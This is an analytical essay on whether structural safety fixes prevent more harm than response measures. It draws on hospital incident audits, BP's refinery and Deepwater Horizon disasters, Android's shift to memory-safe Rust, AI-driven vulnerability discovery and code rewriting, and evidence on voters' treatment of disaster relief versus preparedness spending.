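### Does a strong action prevent more harm?

These findings matter only if actions near the top of the scale work better, and there is little evidence that they do. The audits show that trained reviewers can apply the scale with reasonable consistency, but this doesn't show whether an action they grade as "strong" will save anyone. In Hong Kong, agreement between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the Australian audit, a single researcher graded each report, and the paper gives no agreement figure for strength.

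The same action can also rank differently on different scales. Liberati and colleagues used the version of the hierarchy from industrial safety and placed the standardisation of a process among administrative controls, near the bottom, whereas the VA's scale places it at the top. Measures to reduce noise and distraction are administrative on the industrial scale and intermediate on the VA's. A hospital could therefore make its safety record look better by switching scales.

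Liberati and colleagues object more fundamentally that neither scale accounts for whether an action fits the hazard or is well designed. They prefer an unranked classification, in which a team explains how its chosen measure will act on the hazard it found. This is sensible advice for a team choosing a remedy, but it would make audits much harder, because a reviewer would need to understand every incident and hospitals could defend almost any training course with a plausible story.

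Direct evidence on outcomes is scarce. None of the 11 studies reviewed by Lea and colleagues gave full data on whether incidents recurred, even though preventing recurrence was the most common reason given for investigating them. In one of those studies, local managers, who were hardly neutral, judged that 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better and that none had made things worse. Some earlier support for the ranking comes from frontline staff and safety experts whom Kellogg's team asked which solutions work and last, so it rests on informed opinion rather than a count of later incidents.

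Figures on whether problems recur after a fix are rare, so the usual assumption that structural fixes work better than training has hardly been tested. *The ‘Double Helix’ model of quality monitoring*, a 2026 study of one medical laboratory, recorded whether faults found by external assessors came back after the laboratory acted on them. Faults did not recur after about 95% of the 67 actions based on training, but after only five of the seven changes to the laboratory's software. These faults were failures to meet a quality standard, not injuries. The comparison cannot show that training works better, because there were only seven software changes and staff may well have used them for the harder problems.

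A proper test would need many more strong actions than hospitals produce. If incidents recurred after 20% of weak actions and 10% of strong ones, researchers would need about 200 actions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 18 every two years, Hong Kong's hospitals would take about 22 years to produce 200 strong ones. Recurrence would also be hard to measure, because hospital reporting systems miss most incidents.

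For particular hazards, as with the spinal connectors, the case for a structural fix can be very strong even without such a test. The audits are good evidence that hospitals rarely propose structural fixes after harm, but they do not show that hospitals should have proposed more, or how many patients that would have spared.

### Texas City: a safe place to work, by one measure

Investigations of industrial disasters, unlike the audits, have a known outcome and a record of the alternatives managers rejected. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes components of petrol. They overfilled a distillation tower while instruments gave misleading readings of its level. Hot, flammable liquid escaped through relief valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, then shot out of a stack open to the air. It formed a vapour cloud,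 which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180.

The drum dated from the 1950s. The safer design sends the vapour to a flare, which burns it at a height where it can do little harm. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, concluded in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that a flare would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. Its investigators found that the refinery's owners had passed up several opportunities to connect one:

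- **1992.** The federal workplace safety regulator cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe. It withdrew the citation as part of a settlement with Amoco, the owner at the time, and the drum stayed as it was.
- **1997.** Amoco replaced the drum and stack that later failed. Its own safety standard called for a flare when a unit had a major modification, but it installed similar equipment instead.
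- **2002.** BP, which had merged with Amoco at the end of 1998, considered a proposal from its engineers to connect the system to a flare. It chose a cheaper option.

Investigators also counted eight serious releases from the same stack in the years before the explosion, but the refinery did not treat them as a reason to replace the drum.

Managers paid attention to the refinery's rate of personal injuries, which was low, and the Board found that BP relied on it as an indicator of safety. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme, which weighted safety at 10% and cost at 50%. The rate looked good even in 2004, when three workers died in accidents at the refinery.

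At the same time, BP was cutting costs. It told its refineries to reduce fixed costs by 25% after the merger, and in 2004 it challenged them to cut another 25% the following year. Internal studies from 2002 onward had warned of poor maintenance and ageing equipment. BP put in more money, but the Board judged that it failed to address the core problems. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

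*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) examined BP's safety culture at all five of its American refineries. The panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases, so the problem went beyond one badly run site. This is about the most direct evidence available that an easily understood measure can reassure the people who control a safety budget.

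It is less clear that the injury rate caused the decisions about the drum. Amoco made two of them before BP owned the refinery, and cost is enough to explain the third. The panel also said it did not have enough information to conclude that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs, although it found that the company had not always provided enough. A worse injury rate might have alarmed executives into spending more, but they might just as easily have spent the money on gloves, handrails and driver training, which reduce injuries but do not address the danger of an overfilled tower.

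The Texas City refinery also cut its central training staff from 28 to eight between 1997 and 2004, even though training is one of the easiest kinds of safety work to count. This looks more like general underinvestment in safety, which a reassuring metric made easier to accept, than a shift of money from structural fixes to responses such as training. The capability trap fits parts of the case better, because deferred maintenance left operators with unreliable equipment and fewer people to deal with it.

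Some of the neglected fixes were also cheap. The trailers stood as little as 121 feet from the drum, though nobody needed to be inside them to run the unit. Putting them farther away would have saved most or all of the people who died, without any new refinery equipment. Cost alone cannot explain why the trailers were so close. The refinery had a procedure for reviewing where to put trailers, but the people who used it did not expect a serious explosion in that unit.

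Hindsight makes all of these decisions look worse. Investigators knew which drum had failed and could search decades of paperwork for every missed chance to replace it. They had no reason to search as hard through the files of refineries that had similar drums, low injury rates and budget cuts but never exploded. Without comparing those refineries, nobody can calculate how much any of these features raises the risk. Managers in 2002 also had many other requests for money, and some of the projects they funded may have prevented other accidents.

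The warning in the 2005 plan, the company's own standard on flares and the engineers' proposal all date from before the explosion and were written for reasons that made sense at the time, so they do not depend on hindsight. They show that BP had the information it needed to identify this hazard, whereas most hospital inquiries cannot show that the hospital did.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010, managers from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury that caused someone to miss work. That evening, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed, and the blowout preventer on the seabed failed to close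 it off.

The injury record showed that the crew was good at avoiding falls and crushed fingers. If about 126 people were always aboard, as they were that night, and worked 12-hour shifts, they worked some 3.9 million hours in seven years without a lost-time injury. By the rule of three, the highest plausible rate of such injuries was then about 0.16 per 200,000 hours, which is very low. But seven years without a blowout could rule out only a rate of more than about one every 2.3 years, so the record contained almost no information about whether the crew could control a well.

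The presidential commission on the spill found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had saved the companies time and money, whether or not anyone intended that trade-off. As at Texas City, this makes it hard to separate the influence of the injury record from ordinary pressure to finish the job. The record may have made the crew and their managers overconfident, but investigators could not test what would have happened without it.

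Transocean afterwards told its shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance", measured by its injury statistics, and awarded executive bonuses partly on that basis. Nine of the 11 dead were its own employees. In a company with roughly 18,000 workers, who together work about 36 million hours a year, nine deaths add only 0.05 to the recordable injury rate. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

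## Software records: patching bugs and removing their cause

Software leaves better records than refineries do. Nobody counted the refineries that had drums like the one at Texas City and never exploded, but developers number and publish the security flaws in widely used programs, and the history of the code shows when each line was added and in which language. Google has seven years of data on Android, its phone operating system, from a period when it was removing the cause of one class of flaws. In 2026 AI tools began finding flaws of every kind faster than people could patch them, so we can compare prevention, the slower approach, with a very large repair effort.

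### Memory bugs

A running program keeps its data in blocks of memory. In the older languages C and C++, the programmer must track how big each block is and when the program has finished with it. If a program writes 300 characters into a block with room for 256, the other 44 overwrite whatever is next to the block (a buffer overflow). If it gives a block back but keeps using the old address, it may read or change data that now belongs to something else (a use-after-free). Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who controls the stray data can sometimes make the machine run the attacker's instructions.

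A memory-safe language is a structural fix, like the spinal connector, because it takes over this bookkeeping. Java and Kotlin free each block automatically once nothing refers to it, which somewhat reduces speed and control. Rust does most of the bookkeeping before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner at a time, and the compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that could use the data after its owner has finished with it. Attempts to read or write past the end of a block stop the program instead of corrupting its memory.

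The Rust compiler cannot check some operations needed for low-level work, such as controlling hardware, and programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe". Rust also does not prevent logic errors, such as a login page that accepts the wrong password.

### Android's record

Android's developers began to prefer memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024, according to a post on Google's security blog, which puts the industry norm at 70%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the drop in share wasn't merely due to other flaws becoming more common. Google projected only 36 memory-safety flaws for the whole of 2024.

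Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in the roughly 5 million lines of Rust now in Android. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically for Android's C and C++. The ratio is 5,000, which Vander Stoep cautiously describes as more than 1,000. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even at 5.6 flaws, the top of the 95% interval, Rust's rate would be about 900 times lower. A more serious problem is that people have had many years to find flaws in the C and C++ and much less time to search the Rust. If they have found only a tenth of the Rust flaws so far, Rust's rate is still 500 times lower.

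The unsafe blocks seem to be safer than their name implies. They make up about 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If those lines had memory flaws at the same rate as C code, they would contain about 200.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in a library that decodes images, and Google fixed it before release. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones that use Android's default memory allocator, an older defence that Google had kept. The allocator places inaccessible zones around large blocks of memory, so an overflow causes a crash.

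Rust also made development faster. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom work in both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Nobody assigned the language at random, so the comparison overstates Rust's advantage if teams use Rust for new components and C++ for awkward repairs to old ones. Even so, these figures gave managers early evidence for a structural fix, because revisions and rollbacks appear soon after a change.

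### Why most of the old code can stay

Android achieved this while most of its code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. If the average flaw lasts λ years before someone finds and fixes it, and flaws disappear at a constant rate, the fraction left after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

In Android and the Chromium browser, the average lifetime of a flaw (λ) is about 2.5 years, so half the flaws are gone after 1.7 years. New code therefore has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code (e² ≈ 7.4). An academic study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4. Because most flaws are in recent code, an organisation can remove most of the risk by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving old code unchanged. In Google's simulation, the code base doubles every six years and the switch to safe languages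 takes ten years. Memory flaws fall sharply even though the total amount of unsafe code grows.

To compare prevention with faster repair, suppose a company's developers add 100 memory flaws a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average, so the code contains about 250 at any time. The company can halve the average lifetime by finding and fixing flaws twice as fast, or move new code to a memory-safe language in equal steps over ten years.

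| Policy | Flaws after 5 years | Flaws after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 250 | 250 |
| Repair twice as fast | 127 | 125 |
| Gradual switch to a safe language | 179 | 61 |
| Both | 80 | 16 |

Faster repair is ahead for the first seven years. After that it brings no further improvement, because developers still add 100 flaws a year, while the switch keeps reducing the total. A security chief who expects to stay for three years has a good reason to choose faster repair, even if it is bad for the company.

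The argument has two weak points. First, flaws in Android's old code declined because engineers kept finding and fixing them, so prevention works this quickly only in an organisation that also keeps patching. Second, the average lifetime covers only flaws that somebody eventually found. When the AI company Anthropic announced its bug-finding project in April 2026, its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, only about one flaw in 50,000 would last that long. Old code may hold more undiscovered flaws than the curve implies, and AI tools are now good at finding them.

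### Findings, reports and patches

That project, Glasswing, gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. After a month they had found more than ten thousand serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of this, because companies often patch their own products quietly. But Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and publishes a running count of what happens to the vulnerabilities it finds there. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the count for 22 May and noted that "disclosed" there means reported to a project's maintainers, not made public. The latest figures, from Anthropic (2026), are for 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)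 still gave the same totals for reports and patches on 30 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 times |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 times |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 3.0 times |

Anthropic could truthfully say that patches have grown more than sixfold and that the share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, from 6% to 12%, but a critic could point out that the number of unpatched reports has tripled. Patches amount to less than 2% of candidate flaws, though nobody has independently checked most of the candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94% of those. The confirmed bugs include some that someone else had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example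 because attackers cannot normally reach the code.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to two definitions of a fix. The smaller number covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the larger covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a commercial interest in how the project looks. The larger number is the better measure of repair, but it does not show how many users have installed the patches.

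Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly, and in May serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. Companies that fix their own code can be much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, and business customers using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. But volunteers have to spend time checking reports even when the reports are wrong. Anthropic's scanner produced 34 published reports for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The number of findings for curl is therefore partly a measure of extra work for its maintainers.

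Many of these flaws are memory errors like those Android set out to prevent. About two-thirds of the 95 numbered public records that Anthropic lists are use-after-free errors or reads and writes outside a block. This probably overstates their share of all flaws, since much of the software on the list is written in C or C++. One of them is in a Rust file, in the network monitor Suricata. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. At least one of the two, in the publishing program Ghost, was not a memory error. It let outsiders read a database by inserting commands into a query, which Rust would not have prevented.

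### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

Publicly known software flaws normally receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, while a rival count stood at 97,664 the next morning. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to about 109,300 by 5 December, compared with 47,800 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws, but only about 0.5% of the year's records are due to Anthropic.

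The number of CVE records can rise without software getting worse. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also cites organisations clearing backlogs and open-source projects being examined closely for the first time. Changes in reporting also raise the total, as when the Linux kernel project began issuing its own CVE numbers in 2024 and assigned them to thousands of bug fixes.

In March, a Linux developer suspected that people were finding old bugs faster than they were writing new ones, in which case the flood should eventually subside. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, quoted the comment and replied that this would work only if developers also gave new code the same scrutiny before accepting it, which would make the bug-finding tools a means of prevention. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, saw signs in early November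 that the flood of patches had peaked. By then the overall count had levelled off but not fallen, with 17,001 records in October and 17,223 in November.

The number of flaws that attackers use is a better guide to danger. VulnCheck puts that number at 1,363 so far in 2026, or about 1.4% of the total. The percentage has been stable even though the total doubled. If AI tools were finding only trivial bugs, it should have dropped.

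### The case for patching fast

A phone owner cannot wait seven years for a gradual switch to take effect. Once a flaw is public, attackers can read the same description as defenders, and they are acting on it faster. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, another security company, says the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24, according to Carrier Management (2026). The two figures cannot cover the same set of attacks, because if half the delays last at least 80 days, the average must be at least 40 days, unless attacks that came before publication count as negative delays. Still, both companies found that defenders have less time than last year.

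Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites a rising rate of rediscovery, in which the same flaw is found more than once, as a reason to give maintainers less time before it publishes. From January 2027 they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. These deadlines are easy to monitor, but a team could meet every one and still introduce as many new flaws as before. Like mean time to repair, average time to patch measures how quickly problems are fixed, not how many occur.

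Some response targets are better designed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now sets federal agencies deadlines for fixing flaws based on four things: whether the internet can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. For the most dangerous combination, agencies must fix the flaw within three days and check for intruders. They get no credit under this rule for fixing harmless bugs first.

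Rushing to patch software may also cause failures. In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic, the bank Chase and several Apple services. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to patch, and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes analysts who found that plausible. The evidence is thin, however. Apple blamed a faulty internal update and Chase a software bug, and neither explanation shows that a security patch was involved. The air traffic failure followed a change that was closer to a structural improvement than to a patch. Work to replace old copper wire with fibre-optic cable had flooded an older system with data.

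Chance could also explain the cluster. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, normally records a little more than one large outage a week, according to its research director in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). If outages are independent and average 1.2 a week, about one week in 30 would have four or more. The director thought the timing looked like a coincidence and said outages had been falling since about 2022.

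### Bun's move to Rust

Google advises against rewriting all old code because, by the half-life argument, most of that rewriting would be a poor use of money. A rewrite also replaces code that people have tested for years with code that nobody has used. AI is changing how much a rewrite costs.

Jarred Sumner started Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in 2021. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, but Bun also used a JavaScript engine that frees memory automatically. Mistakes where the two systems met caused leaks and crashes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Sumner considered strict style rules for the existing code, but thought they would be more awkward than Rust and guarantee nothing. Style rules would also have been a weaker action on the VA's scale.

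Sumner had Claude translate the program instead. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the process. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, with one agent writing code, two looking for errors and another applying corrections. They converted 535,496 lines in 11 days. At public prices the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the saving is nearly 80%, not counting the time people spent on preparation and checking.

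The translated program passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms before Sumner's team adopted it in May. It fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version and introduced 19 known bugs, which the team says it has since fixed. About 4% of the code is inside unsafe blocks, the same share as in Android. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

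The first stable release came only on 20 August (Bun, 2026), 14 weeks after the team had merged the code. Shortly before, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* of repeated missed dates and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Writing the code had become quick, as finding bugs had in Glasswing, and checking was now the slow part. A project without thorough tests would have had much more trouble.

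Bun is also a favourable case. No part of it was much more than five years old, so under the half-life argument it had more to gain than a system from the 1990s. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and the company benefits when its model looks good at this work. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) blames the quality of Bun's code for the bugs. Kelley created Zig, so he is not neutral either, but Sumner agrees that other Zig projects did not have the same bugs. A consistently more careful team might therefore have avoided many of the crashes without changing languages. It is too early to say whether attackers will find fewer ways into the new version.

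### How far Android's record carries

Google is judging its own programme, and it has no parallel version of Android that stayed with C++ for comparison. Its engineers were also making the old code safer, which Google thinks may be why the results were better than its simulation predicted. Some of the fall in memory flaws may therefore be due to ordinary repair and testing. The 70% industry norm is only a rough control, because it combines companies with different products and ways of counting.

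Fewer flaws do not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. Security Affairs' *Google GTIG* describes Google's data on flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a patch existed. Cases in mobile operating systems rose to 15, though that category includes more than Android. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of all cases, possibly because they are better defended or because attackers hide their work better.

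The case for cause and effect is still strong. Rust blocks these errors by a known mechanism, the decline followed the change in new code, and the gap in flaw density is too large for the weaknesses in the data to plausibly explain. Even if the age of the code and the choice of projects exaggerated that gap tenfold, Rust would still have at least a hundred times fewer memory flaws per line.

The evidence on value for money is much weaker, because Google's two accounts do not give the cost of training developers, building tools and connecting Rust to the old code. Google is also rich, controls the code and hires the people who write it. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found, as Hendrix and Faler report. A bank can choose a safer language for its own programs, but it has to patch the software it buys and press its suppliers to change.

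## Spending and staffing records: disasters, security teams and AI companies

Google's accounts of Android leave out what the switch to Rust cost, and most organisations disclose just as little about how they divide their safety spending. The American federal government, however, publishes what it spends in each county under each programme, so researchers can compare its spending on disaster relief with its spending on preparedness, and both with how people then vote. Disaster relief has the same advantage over prevention as response metrics do, because people notice a relief payment more readily than a flood that was prevented.

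### How voters treat relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They matched federal spending in about 3,100 counties with disaster damage and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief meant grants after the event, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness included flood-control works, firefighter training and earthquake planning, so only part of it was a structural fix.

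For each county and election, they estimated

vote share = county effect + year effect + β1 × damage + β2 × relief + β3 × preparedness + β4 × previous vote share

where vote share is the percentage who voted for the president's party. Damage and spending are amounts per person over the previous three years, in logarithms so that a few huge payments do not dominate. The county effect absorbs anything lasting about a place, such as its usual politics or its position on a coast. The year effect absorbs whatever moved the whole country, such as a recession. The estimates therefore show whether a county gave the president's party more votes than usual after it had received more money than usual.

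An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party (β2 = 0.454). The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and not significant (β3 = −0.136). Its 95% interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.07, so the same increase in preparedness spending could have gained the party at most about 0.12 points, and a reward as large as the one for relief would have been clear in the results.

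Some of the apparent electoral reward for relief may reflect presidents sending relief to places where they already expect to do well. Counties received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. Healy and Malhotra adjust for the previous vote, but not for swings that a campaign expected. Generous relief also does not always help the president's party. The government paid the Gulf Coast more than $94.8 billion after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but most news coverage focused on the botched rescue, and the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections.

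The effect on votes also depended on who received the money. Relief paid directly to individuals had a coefficient of 0.52, while relief for whole communities, such as grants to clear debris, had one near zero, even though clearing debris is a visible response. People may be rewarding money they receive themselves rather than visible action. Prevention that reaches individual households would help to separate these explanations, but only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. The interval for the effect of that spending is wide enough to include both no reward and a larger reward than relief earned.

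Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, come closer to the right test with their study of a Mexico City programme that helped poorer households cope with water shortages. Neighbourhoods in the programme later gave more support to the party that ran it than similar neighbourhoods outside it did. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French hazard plans reduced the damage disasters did to municipal budgets but won mayors no votes in elections between 2008 and 2020. The results may differ because households notice when they have water, while few people read their town's hazard plan.

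### Do voters dislike prevention or fail to see it?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object to Healy and Malhotra's description of voters as myopic, arguing that election results cannot show what people want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, a clear majority preferred prevention. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

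The researchers also described four hypothetical governors, who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief, and asked people how likely they were to vote for each. They told respondents that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 points for relief.

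People can support a levee in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness on general election ballots, and voters passed nine of them (82%). Voters passed 75% of all measures that legislatures put on the ballot in a similar period. With only 11 disaster measures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 98%, and supporters may have timed some of the votes to follow a disaster. Still, the result suggests that voters have some interest in prevention.

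The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom hear about it. The survey told people exactly what each governor had done, but real voters have to find out for themselves, and relief arrives when reporters are there to cover it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it. If they are right, politicians could gain votes by making prevention easier to see.

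Politicians may not publicise preparedness work because they misjudge their voters. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that state legislators wrongly believed the public cared more about relief than preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on that study, argues that legislators could improve their re-election chances by supporting preparedness. A legislator who expects no credit for a levee has little reason to publicise it, and voters' silence about the levee then seems to confirm the legislator's view.

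Weak evidence suggests that publicity helps preparedness spending win votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' vote share from 1996 to 2000, when the party held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in counties with these communities than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

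### Did the money follow the votes?

Federal spending on relief grew far faster than spending on preparedness over the five elections. The figures below, from Healy and Malhotra, are in 2008 dollars per person and cover the three years before each election.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $0.28 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.02 | $0.14 |
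| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.22 | $0.03 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.75 | $0.05 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $3.55 | $0.05 |

The ratio in the last column fell by more than four-fifths because relief grew nearly 14-fold while preparedness grew only 2.5-fold. The last row overstates preparedness because it includes grants to fire departments that were mostly related to terrorism. Without those grants, preparedness fell to $0.53 per person, the lowest of the five figures, or about one cent per dollar of relief.

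Worse disasters do not explain the growth in relief, because the government also paid a larger share of the damage, rising from 11 cents per dollar before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 one. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis had shifted toward relief partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on failures to help victims. This is close to what the complaint about safety spending predicts, since the public judged the agency on its response and the agency put more into response.

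However, the study includes no case in which voters began to reward preparedness and spending on it then rose, so it cannot show how much of the gap is due to elections. Spending more on relief is also not necessarily a mistake, because some disasters will happen whatever the government builds. Healy and Malhotra say they do not know the best mix of relief and preparedness.

Big disasters make people think about prevention for a while. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The first question allowed two answers and the second only one, which exaggerates the drop, but different wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

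Recent American figures are harder to interpret. Brey (2026), in *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear*, reports that the cancellation of federal grants forced communities to scale back projects to reduce disaster risk that they had spent years planning. Lawrence (2026), in *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*, reports that in November FEMA offered $400 million to reduce flooding and awarded nearly $900 million for "recovery and mitigation". The second amount covers both rebuilding and prevention, so prevention could make up anywhere from about 30% of the $1.3 billion to nearly all of it.

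### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra's best-known figure, which they reached in several steps, is that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. It is relevant to the third claim, that the same money would reduce risk more if organisations spent it on prevention.

They first estimated how damage in a county depends on preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, controlling for earlier damage and relief. Spending 1% more was associated with 0.105% less damage. National damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so that reduction would be worth $49.4 million, while the extra spending would have cost $6.7 million. That is a saving of $7.37 per dollar in a single four-year cycle.

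A floodwall lasts longer than four years, so they added the savings from later cycles. They assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that the works lose 6% of their effect each year:

$7.37 / (1.04⁴ × 1.06⁴ − 1) ≈ $15.

The 95% interval for the 0.105% runs from about 0.02% to 0.19%, which puts the total saving between about $3 and $28 if every other number is right.

The calculation also seems to overstate the savings, because it applies the 0.105% to all the damage in the country, while only 35% of counties received any preparedness money in a typical cycle. A 1% increase in spending doesn't help a county that receives none, unless works in a neighbouring county protect it too. If the counties with spending suffered half the damage, a dollar would save less than $8 in total.

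Healy and Malhotra also caution that their figure is an average over projects the government chose to fund. If it funded the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would achieve less. On the other hand, they count only damage to property and crops, not deaths and injuries, and preventing those may be the main benefit of some projects.

Preparedness would be a very good investment even at half the published return. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending $1 more per person on preparedness, or $291 million in all, would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion. At a return of $8 per dollar, the net gain would be about $2 billion. Relief spending had no significant effect on later damage, as one would expect, since it replaces lost crops.

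Healy and Malhotra compare spending before and after a disaster, which isn't quite the same as comparing structural fixes with response, because their preparedness category includes training for firefighters and other emergency staff. They tested separately whether this kind of preparedness had a different effect on damage, and concluded that the benefit came from the other kinds. But their estimate for response-related preparedness was too imprecise to show whether the effects differed. Trained firefighters may also save lives, which a measure of property damage doesn't count.

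### Why security budgets are hard to read

A security budget seldom divides spending in a way that would reveal drift. Accounts typically record what a company bought, such as salaries, software and outside services, but not how the purchase addressed the risk. An engineer who patches a flaw in the morning and redesigns the faulty component in the afternoon appears as one salary. A contract for login software may cover both security keys and alerts about suspicious logins, which somebody has to read.

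Sorting the money into prevention, detection and response would not solve this. A phishing course would probably count as prevention because it is meant to prevent break-ins, although it relies on staff to notice a fake email. A company that dropped the course and spent the money on security keys would report the same prevention budget, even though it had moved from one of the weakest kinds of action to one of the strongest.

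Large one-off expenses can also mislead. The thousand contractors Bank of America brought in to patch software were a response cost, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how much the bank spends on safer code or how many of the flaws it could have avoided.

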